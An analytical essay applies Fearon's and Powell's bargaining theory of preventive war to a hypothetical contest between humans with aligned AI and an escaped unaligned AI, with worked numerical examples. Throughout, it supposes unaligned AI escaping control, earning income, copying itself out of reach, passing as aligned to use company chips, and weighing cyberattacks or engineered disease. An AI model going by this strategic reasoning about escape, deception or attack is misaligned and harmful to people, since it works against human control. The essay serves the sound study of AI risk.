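# Preventive war between aligned and unaligned AI that grow at different rates

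## Who are the two rivals, and why might they grow at different rates?

A preventive war is a war that one side starts because it expects to be weaker later. The idea comes from the study of war between states, where a declining power sometimes has reason to fight a growing neighbour before the neighbour becomes too strong. The same reasoning could apply to advanced AI. Suppose some AI systems work for people, others have escaped human control and work against people, and both groups hold resources such as chips, money and factories. If one group gains strength faster, the other may conclude that its best chance of winning a war is now.

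Aligned AI tries to do what the humans it serves want. Those humans and their AI together make up the human side. Unaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. For example, an AI that wants most of the world's computing power for its own purpose competes with everyone else who wants computing power, even if it is not hostile in any ordinary sense.

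The contest is hypothetical and needs rather special conditions. There is no war if the human side can switch the unaligned AI off at will, and not much of a war if the AI has a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival can resist or punish it. The interesting case is in between, where each side can hurt the other but neither can yet eliminate it. For example, an unaligned AI might run on rented computers in several countries and earn its own income. The human side could cut its power or destroy data centres, while the AI could use cyberattacks or an engineered disease.

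While both sides can do damage, deterrence may keep the peace. Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. It has to work against two different motives. A side attacks preemptively when it thinks that its rival is about to attack and that striking first is an advantage. It attacks preventively when it expects to be weaker later, even if the rival has no plan to attack. For example, an unaligned AI attacks preemptively if it discovers a shutdown planned for tomorrow and strikes tonight. A government attacks preventively if it bombs a data centre because the AI inside will be out of reach in two years. Proof that the rival plans no attack removes the reason for a preemptive attack, but the reason for a preventive one remains because the rival is still growing.

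### The case for steady shares

The balance between two such rivals might not shift much. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known argument for this in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagined a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%, and asked whether humans could expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

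The argument for "yes" comes from Jessica Taylor, whose work Christiano cites. Taylor divides the humans into 99 groups, each as large as the AI. Each group can do whatever the AI does to gain influence, so if every group is as effective as the AI, all 100 players have the same expected share by symmetry, and the humans' shares add up to 99%. The argument depends on Christiano's assumption that whatever an unaligned AI can do to shape the future, humans with similar resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. "Flexible" means that they can decide later how to use it, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

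The assumption looks sound for ordinary ways of getting rich. If an unaligned AI finds a profitable trade, an aligned AI can make the same trade and use the proceeds for its own goals. The larger side can also copy the smaller side's strategies more easily than the reverse, because a plan that depends on finding partners who share one's values is available to a majority but may be useless to a minority. This implies that a rival with a 20% share today will have about 20% next year, so neither side has a motive for preventive war.

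Taylor's result concerns unit-sum games, in which the players' shares always add up to the same total. War breaks that condition because it destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Christiano gives an example without fighting, in which 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it. The other 99% can't make an equivalent threat, because they would lose far more by carrying it out.

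Christiano thinks the assumption is only approximately true, but close enough to act on while looking for the places where it fails. He adds that a large coalition of humans could also stop a minority instead of copying it, and a preventive attack is one way to do that. Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and did not fight among themselves would probably keep their 99%. He was less sure how they would reach that position. He worried about scenarios in which people deploy unaligned AI without having solved alignment, and he expected the unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources in those scenarios.

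### Why growth might differ

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Some would change how fast a side grows. Others would change how much a given share is worth in a confrontation, or set a side back once without changing the balance afterwards. This difference matters for preventive war, as the burden of making AI safe shows.

Christiano considers the difficulty of building aligned AI the most important reason that one side might be unable to copy its rival's strategy. In the extreme case, people know how to build very capable AI, but every such AI turns out to pursue paperclips. Building one is then an excellent strategy for anyone who wants paperclips, and nobody else can copy it. More plausibly, aligned AI is possible but requires extra testing and oversight, which researchers call the alignment tax. Suppose AI capability doubles every six months and safety work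 delays each aligned system by three months. Because the delay is constant, the aligned side stays at about 71% of its rival's capability. Now suppose that safety work instead slows the research itself, so that the aligned side's capability doubles every seven months rather than six. The ratio of the rival's capability to the aligned side's then doubles every three and a half years, for as long as the difference in growth rates lasts.

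If one side doubles every *a* months and the other every *b* months, where *a* is smaller than *b*, the ratio of the faster side to the slower doubles every 1/(1/*a* − 1/*b*) months. This doubling time depends only on the difference in growth rates, so one side can decline relative to the other even while both grow enormously.

Keeping humans in charge could put the aligned side at a lasting disadvantage. Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, pointed to a tension between deferring to users and competing well. A deferential AI respects its users' mistakes, and people cannot copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that he had in mind broad wishes, closer to "make me money and keep me in control of it" than to "start a car company". He added that the AI people deployed would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources are useful. This reply seems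 right if people are willing to give such broad instructions. If they insist on understanding and approving each large step, the human side can move only as fast as they approve those steps.

The aligned side also has to spend resources protecting humans, because the values it serves are held in human minds. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. Manipulation poses a similar problem, since an attacker can redirect an AI that does "whatever Paul wants" by changing what Paul wants. The obvious defence is to cut off most contact with other people, which few would accept. Christiano notes that machines are vulnerable too, because they rely on a great deal of complicated infrastructure, and that it is unclear which dependence is the greater liability.

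People want things other than future influence, so they may save less than an AI does. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1% of resources invests all of them in long-run influence while humans invest a tenth of theirs, and the AI ends up with around 10% of the influence. He regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics, and adds that a majority might recover some of the lost influence, for instance by taxing savers. That may be a fair account of who shapes the distant future, but it is less reassuring about who would win a war in a given year. Suppose resources double each year when their owner reinvests every gain, and humans consume a quarter of their gains. Human resources then grow by 75% a year and the AI's by 100%, so an AI that starts with a fifth of the total catches up in a little over ten years.

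Unaligned AIs might also work together more efficiently than people do. If their goals are easy to write down, several of them can agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it jointly, whereas people who pool their money need to set up committees to govern it. Scruples about how to acquire resources could slow the human side further. In a reply to Wei Dai, Christiano added that some people may also lose their resources by handing control to an unaligned AI that they mistakenly think is a good idea.

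Access to chips and money, however, mostly favors the human side. The assumption compares groups of similar size, but an escaped AI would start out small and legally own nothing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times the computing power that members of the public can use. If that computing power also speeds up research on the next model, the side with more chips will grow faster. This helps the human side only as long as the AI doing the research is aligned. An unaligned system that a company mistakes for an aligned one would have the use of the company's chips.

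These reasons do not all favour the same side. Which rival would decline is a separate question from how a decline works.

### A running example

The rising side is the one whose chance of winning a war is growing, and its rival, whose chance is shrinking, is the declining side. The rising side begins with 20% of all resources, a quarter of what its rival has. The ratio of its resources to its rival's then doubles every six months. This would happen, for example, if the rising side's resources doubled every three months and the declining side's every six.

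| Month | Rising side to declining side | Rising side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| 6 | 1 : 2 | 33% |
| 12 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 18 | 2 : 1 | 67% |
| 24 | 4 : 1 | 80% |

A ratio of *r* gives a share of *r*/(1 + *r*). Although the ratio grows at a constant rate, the share moves fastest around parity, by 17 points in each of the two middle half-years, and slowly at the extremes. On the same path, the rising side would have held 6% a year before the start, so an observer who watched only shares could have missed its rise for some time.

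The set-up has two more assumptions. The first is that the rising side's probability of winning a war, *p*, equals its share of resources. A power shift is a change in *p*, which here rises from 20% to 80% in two years. The second is that a war destroys 20% of everything at stake, whoever wins. Both sides should therefore prefer some peaceful division to fighting. The usual explanation for why they might fight anyway is a commitment problem, in which the deal fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

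Setting *p* equal to the share is a fairly drastic simplification. It treats chips, money, weapons and people as interchangeable, and it ignores surprise, secrecy and geography. A fifth of the world's chips may be of little use against an opponent who controls the electricity. Small advantages may also matter disproportionately. If the chance of winning depended on the square of the ratio of resources, the five values of *p* would be 6%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 94%, and the same growth in resources between months 6 and 12 would shift *p* by 30 points instead of 17.

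### How fast AI is moving

AI capabilities can change far more in six months than the balance of power between states usually does. The nonprofit evaluator METR tracks AI progress with the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

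The trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A doubling of the time horizon doesn't necessarily mean a doubling of strength, though. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and only some of these would matter in a war. The tasks also have clear scoring, and METR finds that AI agents do worse on messier work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also showed, with 228 tasks and 26 AIs, that increasing the horizon by the same multiple is not always equally hard. Going from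 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, equal multiples are close to equally hard, so this objection is weaker for current models than for older ones.

There is evidence that the pace is itself rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, although the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. With all developers' models included, scores have grown 1.4 times as fast. METR's explanations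 for the difference are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are, so the difference does not necessarily show that Anthropic is pulling away from other developers.

Any given delay leaves the aligned side with a smaller share of its rival's capability as growth accelerates. If the aligned side is always three months behind, it has 71% of its rival's capability when capability doubles every six months, and 56% when it doubles every 3.6 months.

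These figures describe progress in general, not a gap between aligned and unaligned systems. If both sides doubled every 3.6 months, their shares would never change. If one side took 4 months instead, the ratio between them would double every three years, and the faster side's share would take twelve years to rise from 20% to 80%. For that rise to take two years, as in the running example, the slower side would have to take nine months to double.

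## Why would two sides fight a war that costs them both?

Two rivals who can roughly foresee the result of a war would both do better to make a deal that reflects that result, because they would keep what the fighting would destroy. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon treated this as the central puzzle about war and asked what could stop two sensible rivals from reaching such a deal.

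In his view, the usual explanations do not solve the puzzle. One is that a side attacks when it expects to gain more than it loses. That may well be true, but it leaves open why the other side does not offer slightly more than the attacker expects from war. Another is anarchy, but the absence of any authority above the rivals explains only why nobody prevents them from choosing war, not why they would choose it. The familiar argument for preventive war is also incomplete, because a rising side that fears an attack has a strong reason to buy its rival off.

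Fearon's view of war as failed bargaining is now standard. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how, in widely used textbooks, it replaced the older view of war as a costly way to win a prize. Lake and Wan think the main challenge to Fearon's view is doubt about whether leaders are rational.

### The bargaining range

Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two people who have to divide $100. If they fight instead of agreeing, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (an expected $50 minus the $20 cost). Both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, and these splits make up the bargaining range. The range is $40 wide, which equals the total cost of the fight.

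The same arithmetic applies to the running example, in which a war destroys 20% of everything. At the start, the rising side has a 20% chance of winning the 80% that would survive, so it can expect 16% of the total from war. The declining side has an 80% chance, so it can expect 64% and would concede at most 36%. Any division that gives the rising side between 16% and 36% is better for both sides than war.

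| Month | Rising side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Most its rival would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| 6 | 33% | 27% | 47% |
| 12 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 67% | 53% | 73% |
| 24 | 80% | 64% | 84% |

The range is 20 points wide in every row because that is the share a war would destroy. A change in the balance of power moves the range but doesn't eliminate it. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev 2014), a set of lecture notes, adds that even a side certain to lose can hold out for something, because a deal would spare its rival the losses of fighting.

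An outdated division does not cause war by itself either. Suppose the rising side still has only 20% at month 12, when it would expect 40% from a war. It now has a reason to fight, but its rival holds 80% and would also expect only 40% from a war. The rival would rather give up 20 points than fight, so the two sides agree on a new division and stay at peace. However, no single division would be acceptable to both sides at both month 0 and month 12, since the declining side would concede at most 36% at the start and the rising side would accept no less than 40% a year later. The two sides therefore have to keep renegotiating, and both know this from the beginning.

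### Why a deal might fail

Fearon concluded that essentially two things, private information and commitment problems, can keep rational rivals from reaching a deal within the range. He also considered indivisible stakes but gave them less weight.

Some stakes look indivisible. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and control of an AI's off switch might be similar. Fearon argues that rivals can nearly always find a way to bargain over such stakes. One side can pay the other, as the United States did when it bought Alaska from Russia. Rivals can also trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. When they do none of these things, he suspects that domestic politics, not the indivisibility of the stakes, prevented a deal.

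*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) compares war with a lottery that awards the whole prize with the same odds. In the running example, the lottery is worth 20% of the prize to one side and 80% to the other, while war is worth 16% and 64%. The lottery is better for both sides even if the prize is indivisible. It is also better for a side that likes to gamble, which matters because an unaligned AI's attitude to risk might be unusual. But nothing forces the loser of the lottery to hand over the prize, so Powell counts indivisible stakes as a commitment problem.

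Private information works differently, by hiding the bargaining range. If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values the fight at $80 and no split satisfies both. They could clear this up by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate their strength to get a better deal. Some strengths also disappear once the rival knows about them. Before the war of 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and refused to compromise. Japan could not correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. An AI that had found a flaw in its rival's power grid would be in the same position, because the rival would repair the flaw once it knew.

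The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), expects disagreements about who would win to be more likely between AI and people than between states. AI capabilities are hard to measure, there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and people who think of AI as a docile tool might put their own chance of winning at 100%. That last error has little to do with private information, which fits a doubt Fearon raised about his own explanation. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their military chances because an opponent stood firm, as they should if the opponent might know something they don't. He suggested that plain misjudgement may cause more of these disagreements than private information does.

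Commitment problems can cause war even when neither side has secrets, because nobody can force a side to keep a deal that it will gain by breaking. Fearon finds this problem when striking first brings a large advantage, when the stakes are themselves a source of power, and when one side is growing. Goldstein's example of the second case is again the off switch, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute. The third case leads to preventive war, which Fearon modeled separately.

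### The model of preventive war

Two sides divide one unit of something valuable, such as a month's supply of computing power, in each of infinitely many periods. Each period, the rising side demands a share, and the declining side either accepts and keeps the rest or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and each side suffers a one-time loss *c*. The rising side would win with probability *p*1 in the first period and with a higher probability *p*2 in every later period. Both sides know all of this.

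Both sides also value the next period a little less than the present one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a unit next period is worth 0.9 now, and a unit in every period forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Let *c* be 1 and *p*1 be 0.2. A war then costs the two sides together 2 out of 10, or 20% of everything at stake, as in the running example.

If the declining side attacks at once, it has an 80% chance of winning 10 and pays 1, so an attack is worth 7.

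The value of peace to the declining side depends on what the rising side will demand later. Suppose that *p*2 is 0.8. A war in the second period would give the declining side a 20% chance of winning 10, at a cost of 1, so it would be worth 1, or 0.1 in every period. The rising side knows this, so it demands 0.9, which leaves the declining side exactly as well off as a war would. In general, the rising side demands *p*2 + *c*(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor.

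In the first period the rising side is still weak and wants to avoid a war, but the most it can offer its rival is the whole unit. Peace therefore gives the declining side at most 1 now and 0.1 in every later period. Those later shares are worth 0.9 today, for a total of 1.9. An attack is worth 7, so the declining side attacks.

The general condition comes from comparing the same two values:

- Attacking now is worth (1 − *p*1)/(1 − δ) − *c*.
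- Peace is worth at most 1 + δ(1 − *p*2 − *c*(1 − δ))/(1 − δ).
- Attack is worth more when **δ*p*2 − *p*1 > *c*(1 − δ)²**.

With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.01, and the declining side attacks if *p*2 is above about 0.233. If *p*2 is 0.23, the rising side will later demand 0.33, and peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6.7 = 7.03 to the declining side, which makes peace barely possible.

Even a rise from 20% to a little over 23% is enough for a war, because the rising side has so little to offer. If the balance never changed, it would take 0.3 in every period, so the most it can give up to avoid war is its 0.3 in the first period. For the other side, a permanent loss of 3.3 points from the second period onwards is equivalent to losing 0.3 today, so the rising side cannot make up for any larger loss.

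The threshold is also low because the rising side makes the offers, which lets it keep everything that the two sides save by not fighting. If the declining side made the offers, it would keep the savings and would attack only if *p*2 were above about 0.43. Powell's version of the model gives the declining side this advantage, so only a larger shift in power causes war. The threshold also depends on the time horizon. In Slantchev's version, which has two periods and no discounting, the declining side's chance of winning falls from three quarters to one third. Despite this large drop, it attacks only if the war would cost the two sides together less than a sixth of one period's stakes, because it has only one later period in which to suffer from its weakness. The 23% figure depends on these assumptions, so it shouldn't be taken as an estimate for real rivals.

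Both sides would do better under a peaceful deal than in a war. If the declining side received 0.75 in every period, peace would be worth 7.5 to it and 2.5 to the rising side, compared with 7 and 1 for an immediate war. The rising side would agree to this deal, but from the second period on it could demand 0.9 instead of 0.25, and its rival would give in. The declining side foresees this and attacks. Both sides lose because the rising side can't make a binding promise, and the rising side loses more.

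### Fear of the later peace

In Fearon's model, nobody attacks after the balance has shifted. If the declining side waits, it lives in peace and gets a tenth of the stakes in every period. It attacks early because it fears the terms of that peace, not a later attack. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but control over much more of the world's oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power. Similarly, a government might attack an AI that it never expected to attack people, because it expected to have to give way to the AI over electricity, land and law. The later peace could be much worse for people than expensive oil. If *p*2 were 0.9 in the example, the rising side could demand everything, and humans might not survive if they were left with nothing.

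The two sides also agree about the odds throughout, and the declining side attacks because it correctly foresees that the odds will shift against it. This differs from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Better tests of AI capabilities would help with private information, but they would not remove the declining side's motive to attack and might make the coming shift easier to see.

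War can also start without bad intentions. Both sides want to avoid the cost of fighting, and each knows this about the other. The rising side asks for more later because it can get more. An unaligned AI in decline would therefore have the same reason to attack even if the human side wished it no harm. Alignment matters in the model only because it affects whether the two sides want different things, and so whether they have anything to divide.

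Fearon sees some of this logic in 1914. Even if Russia had no plan to attack, it would have pushed harder in the Balkans once it was stronger, and Austria would have had to accept that. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon does not think this logic caused the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia, so fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk a war rather than determined to have one.

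Two changes to the model could prevent the war. In the first, the declining side commits to fighting later rather than accepting larger demands. Fearon notes that its bargaining power would then not fall, so it would not need to attack now. This seems right only for moderate shifts in power. The commitment has the same effect as letting the declining side make the offers, so in the example it works only while *p*2 is below about 0.43. If *p*2 is 0.8, the rising side expects 7 from a later war and would rather fight than accept less than 0.7 per period. That leaves the declining side too little to make waiting worthwhile. The commitment would then prevent war only if the later war cost the rising side about 4.7 instead of 1, or nearly half of everything at stake.

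The other change is for the rising side to give up some of the sources of its strength. If it could hold its future chance of winning at 23%, its rival would accept peace, and the rising side would end up with about 3, compared with only 1 from the war that its growth would otherwise provoke. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack.

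## How large and how fast must a shift in power be to cause war?

In Fearon's model of preventive war, an increase of little more than three percentage points in the rising side's chance of winning is enough to provoke an attack. Real states seem to tolerate larger shifts without going to war. Powell's more general condition is that a shift causes war if it is large compared with the damage the war would do.

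### What the rising side can promise

Powell, like Fearon, models two sides that cannot commit to future divisions, but in Powell's model a war destroys part of the flow of benefits they divide. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) found the same mechanism in several studies of other costly conflicts, including civil wars.

To prevent an attack, the rising side can again hand over at most the whole unit for the current period. For later periods, it can credibly promise only what is left after it takes as much as it could then win by force. The declining side attacks if the two together are worth less to it than attacking.

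With a discount factor of 0.9, a flow of 1 per period is worth 10 in total, and a war that destroys 20% of it leaves 8. If the rising side now has a 20% chance of winning, an attack is worth 80% of 8, or 6.4, to the declining side. If the rising side's chance will be 80% from the next period on, it will be able to win 6.4 by force, which leaves 3.6 for the declining side. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24 to the declining side, so it attacks. If the chance will rise only to 50%, the rising side will be able to win 4 by force, and peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 to the declining side. That equals the value of an attack, so the declining side attacks if the rising side's chance will exceed 50%.

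Let *B* be the value of the whole flow, *R* what the rising side can secure by force now, *R*′ what it can secure by force next period, and *D* what the declining side can secure by force now.

- The declining side attacks if *D* > 1 + δ(*B* − *R*′).
- Because 1 + δ*B* = *B*, this is the same as **δ*R*′ − *R* > *B* − (*R* + *D*)**.

The left-hand side is the one-period increase in what the rising side can secure by force. The right-hand side is the surplus that peace saves. If a war destroys a fraction *d* of the flow and both sides are very patient, the condition becomes **shift × (1 − *d*) > *d***, where the shift is the one-period rise in *p*.

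If a war would destroy 20% of everything (*d* = 0.2), the shift must exceed 25 points to meet the condition. The threshold rises quickly as war becomes more destructive, from 11 points if a war would destroy 10% to 67 points if it would destroy 40%. No shift is large enough if a war would destroy half.

Powell's condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. If the shift in power exceeds the threshold, the two sides fight no matter how they bargain, because even the most generous promise the rising side could keep is too small to satisfy the declining side. A shift below the threshold can still lead to war if the declining side gets a poor deal.

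### Why the threshold is higher than in Fearon's model

The two models differ in the losses from war and in which side makes the offers, and so gains from avoiding war. In Fearon's model, each side loses a fixed amount once, and the rising side makes the offers. In the calculation above, war permanently destroys a fraction of the flow, and the declining side makes the offers. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption separately. The rising side starts with a 20% chance of winning, and the declining side attacks if that chance would later exceed the figure shown.

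| Cost of war | Who makes the offers | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off sum of 1 each | Rising side | 23% | 20.2% |
| One-off sum of 1 each | Declining side | 43% | 22.2% |
| 20% of the flow | Rising side | 25% | 20.5% |
| 20% of the flow | Declining side | 50% | 45.5% |

A one-off loss from war matters little to patient sides. At a discount factor of 0.9, the flow of benefits they are dividing is worth 10, and the two sides together lose 2 of that in a war. At 0.99, the flow is worth 100 and they still lose only 2, so they will fight over a much smaller shift in power. The right to make offers matters because the side that holds it can keep what peace saves, which Powell describes as a cushion against decline. Patient sides will stay at peace through a large shift only if war does lasting damage and the declining side keeps those savings.

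Lasting damage seems the better assumption for a war over data centres, power grids and human lives. The bargaining assumption is harder to defend when the rising side is an AI, which might negotiate far better than people. If the AI took most of the gains from avoiding war, the true threshold would be well below 25 points.

### The advantage of striking first

The same condition explains preemptive attacks. Suppose that striking first raises a side's chance of winning by *f* and lowers its rival's by the same amount. At month 12 of the running example, the two sides are equally strong. If *f* is 10 points, whoever attacks first has a 60% chance of winning and can expect 48% of the total after the war's destruction. Each side then needs at least 48% to stay at peace, and the bargaining range shrinks from 20 points to 4. If *f* is 15 points, each side needs 52%, so no division satisfies both.

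In general, no peaceful division is stable if **2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d***. When *d* is 0.2, this holds if *f* is more than 12.5 percentage points. Powell interprets this as another power shift, because a side that makes an offer instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which raises the rival's probability of winning by 2*f*. This shift can happen even if neither side grows, and it takes only as long as making the offer.

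Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than fight a duel. Neither can trust the other to hold fire, and meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is shot first cannot retaliate.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. They began to worry about the military advantage of striking first only late in the crisis, and they had to weigh it against the political damage of looking like the aggressor. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages more often narrow the bargaining range and so make other causes of war more dangerous. He also points out that some offensive technology could make both sides more cautious,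 if it makes total defeat more likely for each.

The argument from 1914 is weaker for AI because methods of attack and defence could change within months, and a long peace under older technology is poor evidence about what rivals will do with new technology.

The effects of growth and surprise add together. Powell treats them separately, but his condition implies that patient sides fight if (shift + 2*f*)(1 − *d*) > *d*. The largest shift in any half-year of the running example is 17 points, 8 short of the threshold. A first-strike advantage of a little over 4 points for each side would make up the difference. Such an advantage might exist if an unaligned AI were slightly easier to shut down without warning and slightly more dangerous when it had time to prepare.

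### Concessions that add strength

Some concessions, such as high ground in a military dispute or computing power for an AI, strengthen the side that receives them. A declining side might refuse to make any such concession, since each one would strengthen its rival and lead to further demands. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) showed that disputes over such concessions need not lead to war.

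In his model, one side demands some territory in each period, and its rival either accepts the loss or fights. If the rival fights, the odds of winning depend on what each side held before the demand. If it accepts, the new territory adds to the first side's strength from the next period on. As long as the odds change smoothly with territory, the first side can always find a demand small enough that the rival prefers to accept it, and war never starts.

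Suppose again that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that war reduces the rival's payoff by 1, and that the discount factor is 0.9. The taker gains one percentage point per period, so if it starts with 20%, it holds everything after 80 periods without having fought. If territory had no effect on strength, the taker would gain 10 points immediately and then stop. Fear of later demands therefore makes the rival concede those 10 points over ten periods instead of at once, but it doesn't stop the rival from eventually conceding everything.

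The outcome depends on how strongly resources affect the odds of winning a war. If small changes near parity have a large effect, as they would if the odds depended on the square of the ratio of resources, a side that starts well ahead gradually absorbs its rival. If they have a small effect, the two sides move towards roughly equal resources from almost any starting point. Fearon's result implies that people who face a growing AI might never find a single request for more chips or electricity worth a war, and still end up with very little.

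War becomes possible when gaining a little more territory makes a side's odds of winning jump. A river can cause such a jump, because an army that already holds both banks is much harder to stop. In Fearon's model, even a small jump leads to war if both sides are patient enough and one of them would rather fight than keep the present division forever. The same happens if territory can be transferred only in discrete pieces, however small.

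Powell notes that this result would be important if it were robust, because rivers and mountains are common, but he finds that it depends on who makes the offers. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the flow and the side losing strength makes the offers, only a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) is sure to cause war. With *d* at 0.2, this is again 25 points. If the side gaining strength makes the offers, a jump of any size can still cause war.

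Concessions to an AI could shift power gradually or suddenly. Giving it a few more chips each month would change the odds of winning a war smoothly. Letting the AI copy itself onto computers that its makers do not control might change the odds all at once, because the makers could not undo it. The human side could reasonably accept many requests of the first kind and still go to war over one of the second.

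### Small steps that add up

Powell's condition concerns the shift in one period, so whether it is met depends on how long a period lasts. In the running example, the largest half-yearly step is 17 points, which is below the threshold of 25. But if a period lasts a year, the same growth consists of two steps of 30 points, both above the threshold. Fearon's 1996 model gives some basis for choosing the length, since a period in it includes the time it takes to turn new resources into military strength. Still, a declining side that looks ahead cares about all its future losses, not only those before the next round of bargaining.

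Krainin (2015) derived a condition for war that accounts for long-term shifts in power. He found that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, though the war may come only after a delay. This result connects bargaining models with power transition theory, an older account of war that emphasises long-term changes in the balance of power between states.

The running example illustrates the idea, though its numbers are invented and the calculation is not Krainin's. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning stays at 80% after month 24. An immediate attack is worth 0.64 of the whole flow (80% of 0.8) to the declining side.

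At best, peace gives the declining side everything for the first two years. From month 24, the rising side can win 0.64 by force and will accept no less, which leaves the declining side 0.36. If δ is the half-yearly discount factor, the first four half-years account for 1 − δ⁴ of the flow's present value, so peace is worth at most (1 − δ⁴) + 0.36δ⁴ = 1 − 0.64δ⁴ to the declining side. This is less than 0.64 if δ⁴ is above 0.5625, or δ is above about 0.87.

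A side with a half-yearly discount factor above 0.87 therefore fights, even though no single step reaches Powell's threshold. This requires only modest patience, since it means valuing next year at three quarters of this year. With a factor of 0.95, the best possible peace is worth 0.48. The calculation also favors peace by assuming that the rising side can give up everything for two years. If the rising side kept its original 20% during that time, a factor above 0.78 would be enough for war.

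For very patient sides, the condition has the same form as Powell's, but uses the total shift instead of the one-period shift. The total shift here is 0.60, and 0.60 × 0.8 is 0.48, well above 0.2. A very patient side would prefer war to even the best possible peace unless war destroyed at least 37.5% of everything.

If the example starts earlier, the declining side may wait before attacking. On the same path, the rising side would have held 3% eighteen months before the start and 6% a year before. If the declining side has a half-yearly discount factor of 0.88 and can take everything while it waits, it will wait at 3% and attack at 6%, long before the two are close to equal. When its rival holds 3%, attacking immediately is worth 0.776 and attacking after half a year of peace is worth 0.783. When the rival holds 6%, attacking is worth 0.753 and waiting is worth 0.746.

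### Gradual and sudden AI progress

Gradual AI progress can still leave the declining side with a motive for preventive war, depending on how long the shift in power takes relative to that side's patience. The next table varies the time the rising side takes to go from 20% to 80% and keeps the illustration's other assumptions the same.

| Value of next year relative to this year | War follows if the rise takes less than about |
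|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 years |
| 0.90 | 5½ years |
| 0.95 | 11 years |
| 0.99 | 57 years |

With doubling times of 3.6 and 4 months, the shift in power takes twelve years. A declining side that valued next year 95% as much as this year could then prefer the best possible peace to war, but only just. A more patient side, or one that expected worse terms, would not. Small differences in growth may be safe when the declining side is a government that plans a decade ahead, but perhaps not when it is an AI that cares about the distant future as much as the present.

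The economic growth of Japan and Germany in the 1980s is weak evidence that gradual military shifts are harmless. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* notes that the United States did not see their rapid growth as a threat. By contrast, an Iranian decision to build nuclear weapons would transform relations with the United States, even though Iran's economy is not catching up. But Japan and Germany had also decided not to build powerful militaries, so their chance of winning a war did not grow in step with their wealth.

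A sudden advance in AI could shift power by more than Powell's threshold in a single step. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which considers rival countries, estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligent AI. If two equal rivals expect that one of them has a 50% chance of a breakthrough that would guarantee it victory, that rival's expected chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%. This 25-point shift equals the threshold when war destroys 20% of everything. Fear of a more destructive war could still keep the peace. If war would destroy 40%, the threshold is 67 points, and even a breakthrough that was sure to happen would shift the odds by only 50 points.

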